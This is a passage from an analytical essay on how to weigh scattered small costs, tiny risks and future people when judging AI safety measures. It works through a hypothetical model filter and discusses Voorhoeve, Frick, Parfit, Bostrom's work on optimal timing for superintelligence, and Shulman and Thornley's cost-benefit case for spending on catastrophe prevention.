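Parfit later replied that refusing to add up small benefits can leave everyone worse off if we do it repeatedly. *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012), a blog post, quotes his example, the view that we should give one person another year of life rather than give any number of others one more minute each. Suppose a million people face this choice a million times, with a different person in line for the extra year each time. Each person gains one year if they always choose the year, but about a million minutes, or 1.9 years, if they always choose the minutes.

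The reply depends on everyone getting a turn to benefit, but the man in the transmitter room may never watch enough football to make up for the shocks. Safety rules are closer to what Parfit had in mind, since a government makes thousands of them and usually doesn't know whom each will save. If it adopted every rule that saved a life at a small cost per person, the costs could eventually leave everyone much poorer.

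### Adding only claims that are close enough in strength

Limited aggregation is a compromise between always adding up people's competing claims and never doing so. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) starts from two judgements that many people share. The first is that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. The second is that we should save one person from death rather than save any number of people from a very minor harm.

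His principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, fits both judgements. Patrick Tomlin sets it out in *On Limited Aggregation*. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. A person's claim is stronger the more help would improve her life, and the worse off she would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. We then add up the relevant claims, weighted by their strength, and choose the option with the larger total. As Mann (2026) puts it, a headache is so much less serious than a premature death that no number of mild headaches can outweigh one such death.

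Voorhoeve defends the cut-off in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (2017). He argues that we should count a person's claim only if we could sympathise with her wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We can understand why someone facing a lifetime in bed might want to be helped ahead of a dying stranger, but not why someone with a headache would.

If we compare the filter's costs with actual deaths, a user's $2.50 is irrelevant, and so is a researcher's $60. If the filter ended some researchers' careers, those losses might be serious enough to count, and the number of careers would then matter. The principle does not specify exactly how close in strength two claims have to be.

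Limited aggregation also has trouble with combined choices. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* discusses an objection from the philosopher Joe Horton, using four harms: death, paraplegia, a lost limb and a lost finger. Suppose that two cases of each harm are as bad as one case of the next worse harm, and that a lost limb is relevant to a death but a lost finger is not.

| Choice | Option 1 prevents | Option 2 prevents | Better option |
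|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 death | 5 lost limbs | Option 2, since 4 lost limbs equal a death |
| Second | 100 cases of paraplegia | 1,000 lost fingers | Option 2, since 400 lost fingers equal 100 cases of paraplegia |
| Both together | 1 death and 100 cases of paraplegia | 5 lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers | Option 1, since fingers don't count against a death |

A hospital that makes the two choices separately picks option 2 both times, but when it makes them together, it picks option 1, although no patient's condition has changed. Hart shows that every version of limited aggregation has this feature and argues that we can accept it. The presence of a death can change how much a lost finger matters, just as a football team with better individual players can lose to one that plays well together.

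Hart does reject some versions of the view for a worse fault. They imply that a hospital about to help a dying man's ward should switch to another ward after new patients arrive, even though 100 people facing paraplegia have joined the dying man and only five people facing the loss of a limb have joined the other ward.

Even the better versions of limited aggregation could lead a regulator to approve two safety rules separately but reject them as a package. Horton also argues that limited aggregation gives unacceptable results when people make several risky decisions in a row. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same conflict arises without risk, and instead rejects the principles about choice over time that Horton relies on.

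### A small chance of death or an actual death

The harms in these cases are certain, whereas the filter only lowers each person's risk. Contractualists disagree about whether the strength of a claim depends on the small reduction in risk that everyone gets ex ante or on the deaths that the filter prevents ex post.

Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) discounts each claim by its probability. Rüger explains the difference with one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of death.

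About 1,000 children will die with the second vaccine, and each has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so an ex post contractualist chooses the first. Frick chooses the second because it gives every child better prospects. If full health counts as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0, the second vaccine gives each child an expected value of 9.99. Whatever happens, we could tell each child that we did what was best for them given what we knew.

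The two views can also lead to different conclusions about the filter. Suppose again that one million researchers each bear a cost of $60 and the other users $1.92 each. The claims in the table are ex ante, so each user's cost is reduced by the value of her own protection.

| How the cost falls | Strongest claim against the filter | Strongest claim for it | Ex ante verdict | Ex post verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
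| $2.50 on every user | $0.83 | $1.67 | Keep | Keep |
| $60 on each researcher | $58.33 | $1.67 | Remove | Keep |

If the cost is spread evenly, a bystander has the strongest claim, so the ex ante view supports the filter. If the cost is spread unevenly, a researcher's claim is 35 times as strong as any bystander's, so the ex ante view rejects the filter however many bystanders there are. An ex post contractualist keeps the filter in both cases, because the comparison is between a $60 cost and a death.

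The ex post calculation is more complicated than this, because the filter has only a one-in-2,000 chance of preventing an attack in any given year. Rüger thinks that ex post contractualists should consider how likely the deaths are. If we value a death at $10 million and multiply by one in 2,000, the claim is worth $5,000, still far more than $60. On Frick's view, we multiply instead by the chance of saving a particular person, which is 3,000 times smaller, so the claim is worth $1.67.

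Rüger mainly objects that the ex ante view gives too much importance to whether we know who will be harmed. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of thick glass. We must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, which would kill the person inside, or at the other 25, which would leave each occupant slightly but permanently disfigured, at 9.5 on the same scale.

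If we know who is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that we should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, we should therefore let one person die to spare 25 others a fairly minor injury. Rüger sees this as the kind of addition that contractualism was meant to avoid.

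The filter raises the same problem. If nobody can tell which million users are the researchers who will lose $60 each, every user has an expected cost of $2.50, and the ex ante view supports keeping the filter. Once the developer identifies the researchers, the ex ante view supports removing it, even though the losses and the expected deaths are the same. In practice, identifying the researchers lets the developer compensate them or give them a less restricted model. That is a good reason to reduce their losses, but it doesn't justify removing the filter that protects everyone.

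Frick accepts that his view sometimes goes too far. It favours rescuing one trapped miner over spending the same money to cut other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%, because none of them has as strong a claim as he does. If there are 1,000 other miners, choosing the rescue means about 20 more expected deaths. Frick thinks that, above some number of deaths, we should also consider the overall loss of life. He could approve the filter for that reason, since it affects 50 expected lives a year. Rüger considers this ad hoc and points out that ex post contractualists could use the same remedy when their own view gives bad results.

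Barbara Fried doubts that either side can avoid adding up effects across people. In *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* she argues that many of the alternatives are themselves forms of aggregation, and that the rest would rule out all action if we applied them to ordinary risks. The second criticism is a serious problem for a strict ex post view, on which a possible death outweighs any number of small losses. Under that view, a developer could not release a model that gives millions of people modest benefits but slightly raises the chance of an attack, even with the filter.

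### Cut-offs for negligible risk

A simpler response to tiny risks is to ignore them. US regulators have often treated a lifetime cancer risk of about one in a million as negligible. Without a cut-off, a cost-benefit analyst counts every fraction of a risk. If she ignored any change in yearly risk below one in a million, the filter's benefit would fall from $500 million to zero. The filter would then fail the test, because it would still cost $250 million.

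She would also ignore the attack, because even without the filter each person's yearly risk of dying in one is only one in three million. In a country of 300 million people, ignoring yearly risks below one in a million can leave out up to 300 expected deaths a year, a loss valued at $3 billion.

The result also depends on the period she chooses. Over 75 years, the filter lowers a person's risk of death by about one in 80,000, well above the cut-off. As with marginal risk, small additions can each pass when judged separately. If ten companies each added a yearly risk of one in two million, each would stay below the cut-off, but together they would cause 1,500 expected deaths a year.

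Some cut-off is sensible, since analysis costs money and very small estimates are often guesswork, but it would be better to apply it to the total effect than to the effect on each person. A regulator could then skip a detailed study of a rule whose total costs and benefits were below $1 million, without ignoring small risks to 300 million people. The cut-off should also treat costs and benefits alike. Most users would hardly notice a loss of $2.50 a year, so a per-person cut-off applied consistently would exclude that loss along with the small benefits.

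Pareto tests make the opposite mistake, because one user's loss of a single cent could block the whole $500 million benefit.

### The slow loss of checking skill

Precautionary rules usually respond to the threat of a catastrophe, so they may miss harms that build up slowly without one. AI could cause such a harm by eroding people's ability to check its work. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) presents a theoretical model of how this could happen but does not measure whether the effect is large in practice.

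In the model, each person has an unaided ability to reason and check, *k*, and a "cognitive debt", *b*, made up of AI-assisted work that she could not reproduce, verify or correct herself. In the next period these become

*k*′ = (1 − *δ*) × *k* + *ℓ*(*1* − *a*) + *ν* × *x*

*b*′ = (1 + *r*) × *b* + *d*(*a*) − *ρ* × *x*.

Here *a* is the share of demanding mental work she hands over to AI, and *x* is the effort she puts into practising without it. Her skill fades at the rate *δ*, but she rebuilds it by doing some work herself (the term with *ℓ*) and by practising. Her debt grows at the rate *r*, because existing gaps in her knowledge make new ones more likely, and relying on AI adds *d*(*a*) to it. The term *ν* measures how much practice raises her skill, and *ρ* measures how much it reduces her debt.

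As debt grows relative to skill across society, a widespread failure becomes more likely and more damaging. But people in the model judge the risk by how often failures have happened. After each period without a failure, they multiply their estimate of the risk by 1 − *λ*, where *λ* is how quickly they learn from experience. If they start at 30% and *λ* is 0.1, their estimate falls to about 10% after ten such periods. They then rely on AI even more, which raises the true risk.

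This result depends heavily on Meng's assumptions that debt grows faster than skill fades and that people draw the wrong lesson from a quiet period because they can't see how dependent society has become. The proof that debt keeps rising relative to skill also leaves out practice, the main way people in the model can reduce it. Meng cites an experiment in which consultants who relied heavily on AI did worse than others on problems beyond the system's abilities, but this is evidence of short-term over-reliance, not of a lasting loss of skill.

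Still, such a harm would be easy to overlook. Meng treats society's capacity to check AI systems as a public good, because everyone benefits when many people can catch the systems' mistakes. Suppose each of the 100 million users in the example loses enough skill to cost the country $3 a year in undetected errors. One user's loss of skill costs each inhabitant a millionth of a cent a year, but all the users' losses together cost each inhabitant $1 a year. The total is $300 million a year, more than the filter costs.

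One remedy would be to require professionals to pass regular exams without AI. A Pareto test would reject this if it left even one professional worse off. A cost-benefit analyst would include the $300 million if she had an estimate of it, but she could miss it if she compared each year only with the year before. A developer's capability thresholds would not help, because they track what a model can do and don't measure people's loss of skill.

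A broader precautionary rule might work better. The Rio Declaration covers serious damage whether sudden or gradual, and Meng argues that precaution makes sense because losses can accelerate as society approaches a point of fragility. But somebody still has to notice that many small losses add up to a serious threat.

### Who responds to a consultation

Governments can also overlook scattered effects because the people affected rarely organise. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake can usually organise to defend their interests, but when a group is large and each member has little at stake, most members free ride on the efforts of others.

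If the government invited comments on a rule requiring the example filter, a bystander who would gain $1.67 a year would have little reason to spend an evening writing one. The one million researchers would lose $60 million in total, and they have universities and professional societies that can object for them. A developer that expects to lose $50 million in sales can hire lawyers. Bystanders would gain $333 million in total, but a regulator that counted the responses might conclude that hardly anyone wanted the rule.

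The people the filter saves will not write in either, because they will never know it saved them. The regulator should still read the objections carefully, since researchers know best which harmless requests the filter blocks. But it should not treat the number of objections as a measure of the total loss. It could also survey a random sample of the public, or pay someone to represent people with small stakes.

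Olson's argument can also help explain why some rules are too strict. A large developer that already has a filter has a strong reason to lobby for a law requiring one if the law would mainly burden its smaller rivals. Users who would each pay a little more have little reason to oppose it. People who each stand to gain a little do sometimes organise, especially through campaign groups or after a disaster has drawn attention to a danger.

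### Taxes and liability

Taxes can make a developer take account of scattered harm even if no victim complains. Suppose the government taxes the example developer for the expected deaths among bystanders. The tax is $667 million a year without the filter and $333 million with it. Adding the filter saves the developer $333 million, more than enough to compensate users for their entire $250 million loss. However, the government has to estimate the chance of an attack to set the tax.

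*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* adds that tax authorities already know how to assess, collect and audit payments, and that the revenue could fund the oversight of AI. It also warns that companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes, and that harms such as discrimination may be poorly suited to taxation.

Meng proposes to address the loss of checking skill with a tax on AI use that rises with society's ratio of cognitive debt to skill. Nobody can observe that ratio directly, so the tax would be based on the overall share of AI use instead. A tax on all use would also fall on a student who learns from an AI tutor and becomes better at working alone.

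Liability requires the developer to pay only after harm occurs. Nobody would sue over a loss of $1 a year, although victims could combine their claims in a class action if they could trace the harm to a particular company. Liability also gives developers too little incentive to prevent very large harms. An attack that killed 100,000 people would cause $1 trillion in losses at the example's VSL, but a developer worth $50 billion could not lose more than that. The filter lowers the yearly chance of an attack by 0.05 percentage points, so it would save the developer at most $25 million a year in expected damages, a tenth of what the filter costs.

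## Counting people who do not yet exist

People not yet born can't sue a developer or answer a consultation, but they may have more at stake in a safety intervention than anyone alive. In one version of the example, the filter also lowers the yearly risk of human extinction by one in ten million, which is worth $1.00 to each living person. Suppose that ten billion more people will live if humanity survives, about the number born in 80 years at today's rate. At $10 million a life, raising the chance that they will live by one in ten million is worth $10 billion, 40 times what the filter costs its users.

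Adding that sum to the total is difficult because future people cannot bargain or consent, the filter affects which people will exist, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone loses by never existing.

### Nobody to bargain with

In the original example, bystanders could pay users $0.42 each and everyone would be better off. Future people would benefit too, but they have no way to pay. A government could borrow money to compensate the users and have later taxpayers repay it, so that some of the people who benefit would pay. But those taxpayers would not have agreed to this, and a government could use the same method to make them pay for things that benefit only people alive now.

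A trustee could speak for future people much as a guardian speaks for a child, except that the guardian knows which child she represents, while the decision itself affects which people the trustee represents. Some people will exist only if the developer adds the filter, and others only if the developer leaves it out. Each group would presumably prefer the choice that leads to its own existence.

### A policy changes who is born

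Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, a reply to the philosopher Ingmar Persson, lists generous parental leave among the choices that affect who will exist. Even a filter could have this effect. It might keep a biologist at work for an extra evening, so that she later conceives a different child, and that child's life might then affect when other people meet and have children. After 200 years, the populations with and without the filter might have nobody in common. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes an exception for fertilised eggs and foetuses, whose later lives a policy can still improve or damage.

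A policy can change who is later born, which undermines any Pareto test that compares how particular individuals fare. Suppose that repealing a safety rule saves everyone alive today a little money, but the people of 2226 then have lives worth 50, on a scale where any life above zero is worth living. If the rule had stayed, different people would have lived in 2226, with lives worth 90. The repeal makes nobody in 2226 worse off, because they would not have existed without it. Everyone alive today gains and no particular person loses, so the repeal counts as a Pareto improvement. Judging by people's prospects beforehand (ex ante) doesn't help, since someone who exists in only one of the two outcomes has no prospects in the other.

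*Against Person-Affecting Views* (2009), a blog post, uses the problem to argue for caring about the world as a whole rather than only about the particular people in it. Its extreme example is a world in which everyone alive is sterilised, so there are no later generations. Most people are unhappy about this, but their lives go on. But someone who cares only about particular people can also condemn the sterilisation, because it makes the living unhappy. The example clearly separates the two views only if the living don't mind being the last generation.

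### Comparing positions instead of people

One repair is to compare whoever occupies the same position in each outcome. Suppose that only two people will be alive in 2226.

| Position | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Worse off | Ana, 50 | Carl, 60 |
| Better off | Ben, 70 | Dina, 90 |

The worse-off person with the rule is better off than the worse-off person without it, and the same is true of the better-off person. We can therefore call the rule an improvement even though it benefits neither Ana nor Ben.

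The result depends on how we define a position. If Ana and Dina are each the elder of their pair, comparing people by order of birth gives a different result, because the younger person has 70 without the rule and 60 with it. The ex ante Pareto principle had a similar problem when one person fitted several descriptions.

Comparing positions instead of particular people also gives up the main moral appeal of a Pareto test, that nobody has to sacrifice for anybody else. Suppose Ana and Ben are both alive today, and another rule raises Ana from 50 to 71 and lowers Ben from 70 to 50. The worse-off position stays at 50 and the better-off position rises from 70 to 71, so the rule passes even though Ben loses 20. An analyst could avoid this by comparing positions only for future people and still comparing outcomes for each living person.

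Extinction is harder to evaluate because it leaves every later position empty. To compare Dina's 90 with an empty position, we have to decide what an empty position is worth.

Another repair is to give every future person a claim to a decent life. A policy then wrongs people whose lives fall below that standard, even if they would not otherwise have existed. This counts the worst outcomes as wrong, but if a decent life has a welfare level of 50, it gives no reason to prefer a future where everyone is at 90 to one where everyone is at 60. It also gives no reason to prevent extinction, since people who never exist have no claims.

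### Is never existing a loss?

Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics*, summarizes the idea behind person-affecting views with the slogan that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. On such a view, if humanity goes extinct, the people who would otherwise have lived lose nothing, because they never exist. The total view instead adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, so each additional happy life makes the world better.

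Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, describes intuitions for and against valuing the creation of happy people. Future lives could contain the joy, knowledge and love that make our own lives valuable. But if we decline to create a happy person, no existing person is worse off, so the choice seems to have no victim. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, defends a person-affecting view with a similar contrast. If you fail to rescue a drowning stranger, the stranger has a complaint against you, but if you fail to create a happy person, nobody does.

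Person-affecting views are also attractive because the total view implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If ten billion people each have a well-being of 90, their total is 900 billion. If a trillion people have lives barely worth living, with a well-being of 1 each, their total is 1,000 billion, so on the total view their world is better.

However, *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, a forum post, points out that the usual defence of these views has unwelcome implications. The defence combines Arrhenius's slogan with the claim that existing can't be better or worse for a person than never existing. Together, these imply that creating a happy person isn't good, but also that creating a miserable person isn't bad, and that creating barely happy people is no worse than creating different people who are very happy.

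Many philosophers try to avoid the first of these results with an asymmetry. As Thornley explains it, we must not create people who would have bad lives, but we are free to decide whether to create people who would have good ones. This can make humanity's survival look undesirable. If 1% of the ten billion future people would have lives not worth living, those 100 million lives count against survival, and the other 9.9 billion don't count in its favour. A defender could say that happy lives offset miserable ones but add no value beyond that, but would then have to explain why happiness matters only up to that point.

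Treating the addition of happy lives as neutral also makes outcomes hard to rank. Suppose we can create nobody, a person with a life worth 60, or a different person with a life worth 90. If adding either person leaves the world exactly as good as before, the two additions are equally good, although almost everyone would prefer the life worth 90.

Persson tries to solve the problem by counting people who never exist, for whom he claims non-existence is worse than a good life. *Persson's Merely Possible Persons* replies that his argument is invalid and has false premises, and that we can explain our duties about having children without giving moral standing to merely possible people.

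Under the total view, an analyst would add the filter's whole $10 billion benefit to future people, while under a strict person-affecting view only the $1.00 benefit to each living person would count. Both views have serious difficulties, so an analyst might compromise by giving each future life a tenth of the weight of a present one. The benefit to future people would then be $1 billion, still four times the filter's cost.

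### Discounting later lives

An analyst who counts future people must also decide whether to discount benefits that arrive later. Economists usually start from a formula that goes back to the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey. One version of it is

discount rate = *ρ* + *L* + *μ* × *g*.

*ρ* is pure time preference, the rate at which we discount well-being only because it comes later. *L* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that wipes out the benefit. The last term accounts for growth in wealth, where *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person and *μ* is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

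Time preference is the most controversial of these. People often want good things sooner, and a democratic government might respect that. But wanting one's own pleasures sooner does not obviously justify counting someone else's life for less. At a time preference of 3% a year, one death today matters as much as 369 deaths 200 years from now. Ramsey himself thought such discounting was indefensible.

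The chance of catastrophe is a better reason to discount. If the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, there is an 18% chance that nobody will be alive in 200 years for the filter to save. This reason applies even if future people matter as much as we do.

Economic growth is a good reason to discount money but a weaker one to discount lives. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people in 200 years will be about 52 times as rich, and an extra dollar will mean much less to them. But they will probably also pay far more to avoid a risk of death. If the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises in proportion to income, it will grow from $10 million to about $525 million. An analyst who discounts for growth while holding the VSL at $10 million therefore undervalues their lives.

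Governments use different discount rates. The 2022 edition of the UK Treasury's Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending, sets *ρ* at 0.5%, *L* at 1%, *μ* at 1 and *g* at 2%, which gives a discount rate of 3.5%. The rate falls in steps for later years, reaching 2% for years 126 to 200. For risks to health and life, the Green Book drops the growth term and starts at 1.5%. In the United States, the 2023 version of Circular A-4 lowered the standard rate to 2%, but it has been withdrawn. The 2003 version, now back in force, requires analyses at 3% and 7%, and allows an additional analysis at a lower rate when a rule has important effects on later generations.

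The table shows what the filter's $10 billion benefit would be worth today if all ten billion lives lay 200 years ahead.

| Discount rate | Value today | More than the $250 million cost? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | Yes |
| 1% | $1.4 billion | Yes |
| UK rates for health and life | $1.1 billion | Yes |
| UK standard rates | $62 million | No |
| 3% | $27 million | No |
| 7% | $13,000 | No |

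The break-even rate is about 1.9%. But if the VSL grows by 2% a year, the value at a 3% discount rate rises from $27 million to about $1.4 billion, so the assumed growth in the VSL can matter as much as the discount rate.

Even without this benefit, the example safeguard protects living people by more than enough to justify its cost. The discount rate could determine whether a safeguard with the same benefits is worthwhile if it cost $1 billion a year. Living inhabitants would receive $500 million of protection from attacks and $300 million from the lower risk of extinction, which is $200 million less than the cost. Benefits to future people would cover that gap at a discount rate of 1%, but not at 3%.

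### Why the total view favours safety over speed

Ten billion future people is a small number by the standards of this debate. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom considers how many people an advanced civilisation could support in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumes ten trillion stars, each able to support ten billion people. On these figures, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. His estimate is far higher if computers could run human minds.

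Bostrom concludes from this that reducing the risk of extinction should take priority over developing technology quickly, because a delay loses only a small part of the future while extinction loses all of it. If the resources of the supercluster last a billion years, one percent of that future is ten million years, so a total utilitarian should accept a delay of about that length to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. By the same reasoning, the filter's cut of one in ten million would be worth a delay of 100 years.

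Bostrom says some discounting would not change the conclusion, but a constant annual rate of even 1% would change it completely. At that rate, delaying the whole future by one year would lower its value by about 1%, so cutting risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about a year.

The argument also assumes that future lives would be worth living and that their value doesn't fall much as their number grows. Bostrom considers the first assumption modest, since most people think even present lives are usually worthwhile. The second is less secure, because someone who values variety might doubt that the ten-trillionth similar life adds as much as the first. Bostrom replies that the conclusion still holds if a significant part of the value keeps adding up.

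### Will the danger pass?

The philosopher David Thorstad questions the astronomical value of reducing risk without rejecting the total view. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that surviving this century is worth much less if humanity will probably die out soon afterwards. In his simplest model, every century in which humanity survives has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then

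*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*.

If *r* is 20%, this equals four centuries. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk, and leaving later risks alone, adds

*f* × *v*.

The risk *r* cancels out because a higher risk gives us more to remove but also shortens the future we save. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one more century. Cutting a 20% risk by one percentage point removes a twentieth of it, which is worth five years, compared with ten million years in Bostrom's calculation.

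People who expect enormous benefits usually reply that the present is unusually dangerous, and that humanity may become much safer once it has spread to other planets or learned to control advanced AI. If the risk falls close to zero after this century, cutting it by one percentage point today is again worth about 1% of a very long future. Thorstad doubts there is good evidence for such a large and lasting fall. A high estimate of today's risk is therefore not enough to support Bostrom's conclusion, which also depends on a low estimate for the distant future.

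This objection mostly does not apply to the example's $10 billion, which includes less than a century of births. Thorstad's argument removes the reason to fund the filter before everything else, but there is still a reason to count future people.

### When only living people count

Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about particular people should put more emphasis on speed, since living people might die before they could benefit from advanced technology. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this argument to AI far beyond human ability. He compares launching such AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day without it.

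His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. Superintelligence could cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it at once has a probability *x* of killing everybody, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any *x* below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the size of the gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%. If people discounted the later years of their own lives at 3% a year, it would be about 44% even with the full 1,400 years.

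The choice is rarely between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ of 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. Safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe at a rate *r*. Solving his equations, we find that waiting raises life expectancy until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

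Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, so that *r* is about 0.105. The best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19%, after a little over nine years. After that, the expected years of life lost by people who die waiting exceed the expected years that the added safety gains for everyone else.

A fuller version discounts later years at 3%, makes life after a successful launch twice as good, and includes some aversion to gambling with one's lifespan. Bostrom gives the best delays for a range of assumptions, including these:

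| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | 4 days | 4.4 years | 46.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |
| 50% | 4.4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 90% | 7.2 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.9 years |

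Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety work makes slow but real progress. If progress is fast, researchers soon finish most of the work, and if there is no progress, waiting does not reduce the risk.

The timing of a pause also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a system that is ready to launch, then slow down as they solve the easier problems. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. If researchers can also test the system, launching it once it passes is better than waiting for a fixed period.

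The best launch date differs between people. The old and the sick may die before a later launch, so they have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually shorten the delay. This weighting would lengthen the delay if life beyond about 70 added little value, because the young would then have much more to lose than the old. Bostrom rejects that assumption for a world in which old people could regain their health.

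His results leave out future generations, and he does not claim that they support any particular policy. A pause could also go wrong, for example by pushing development into less careful countries or by becoming permanent. But if medicine were about to slow ageing without superintelligence, waiting would do much less harm and the best delay could be far longer.

### Objections to the surgery comparison

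In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom's decision to leave out future generations. He finds it surprising because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to them, and he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to study this question first. He worries that policymakers will treat the results as advice despite the disclaimers. That would be a serious mistake, because the answer changes a great deal once people care even modestly about later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting 20 years instead of nine would lower it from 19% to 6%. By the simple model's formulas, the longer wait would reduce living people's life expectancy by only about 11%, from about 910 years to 813.

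Häggström also objects that the analysis counts people's well-being rather than what they want. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, but plenty of people care about their descendants or about humanity's survival. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because older people may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want faster progress for their grandparents' sake. But his argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

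Häggström's third complaint is that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Surgeons ask patients before they operate, but here one group would be deciding for everybody. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he proposes the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This is a reasonable minimum for a decision of that size, though a majority of the living could still vote to gamble with the existence of everyone who might come later.

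He says the calculations sometimes favour launching immediately even at a 95% risk. This is true only in the simplest case, with no discounting and no prospect of making AI safer. In that case, launching would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 70. In the fuller version, with the same risk and no safety progress, the best choice is never to launch.

The assumption about ordinary deaths also shortens the best delay. In the model, about one person in 40 dies each year, or around 200 million people. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, less than 1% of the population. The model gets the average remaining lifespan right but places too many deaths in the first few years. With a yearly death rate of 0.8%, the best delay in the same case rises from about nine years to about 20. The true answer lies between the two, because the death rate would rise as today's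 population aged.

Like Jones's model, Bostrom's simple model treats a 90% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of a random 90% of people. If the survivors would live 1,400 years, both raise average life expectancy. Few people would accept the certain death of 90% of people, and anyone who cares about later generations should find the 90% chance that everyone dies worse, since it would probably leave nobody to have children.

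### What voters would pay for

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that governments could justify much more spending on safety without settling how to count people who do not yet exist. They apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. For the next 100 years, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so an American's risk of dying in one during the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

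Ord's figures for AI and pandemics cover only disasters that permanently destroy humanity's potential, which could make them too low for this purpose. They are also judgements rather than measured frequencies, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative.

They propose a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes vaccines and protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, steps to prevent nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They assume the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

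| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.055 percentage points |
| Expected American lives saved, out of 330 million people | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting for ten years at 7% | $646 billion |
| Share that goes to Americans alive today (80%) | $517 billion |

The package passes a cost-benefit test even with a low value of a statistical life (VSL), a high discount rate and no weight on foreigners' lives. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a VSL of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

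The weakest step is the assumed cut in risk, which is supported by an illustration rather than a full argument. On the cautious figures, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. That is plausible if the risk is 1.85%, since the package would have to remove only about a thirtieth of it. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the package would have to remove a third of it. The calculation also provides little evidence about AI in particular, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the estimated spending. A regulator would still need separate evidence that AI safety and governance measures work.

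Counting future people fully would justify far more spending. In Jones's model, the best level of spending nearly doubles when the model also counts as many future people as there are people alive today, and if there are astronomically many, almost any sacrifice could be worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley suggest that a government could pay researchers to stop working on slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave and train to restart civilisation. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for these measures. Most citizens would reject such a programme, and no democratic government could keep it going.

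Shulman and Thornley think that policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of permanent collapse by almost as much as policy that also counts future people, because the best measures for protecting the future mostly protect living people too, and later measures add less once the first are in place. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease spreads and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. If safer laboratories halve the first chance, the total risk falls by half a percentage point. If monitoring has already halved the second chance, the same laboratories reduce the risk by only a quarter of a point. The example supports the claim of diminishing returns, but they do not estimate how much risk would remain.

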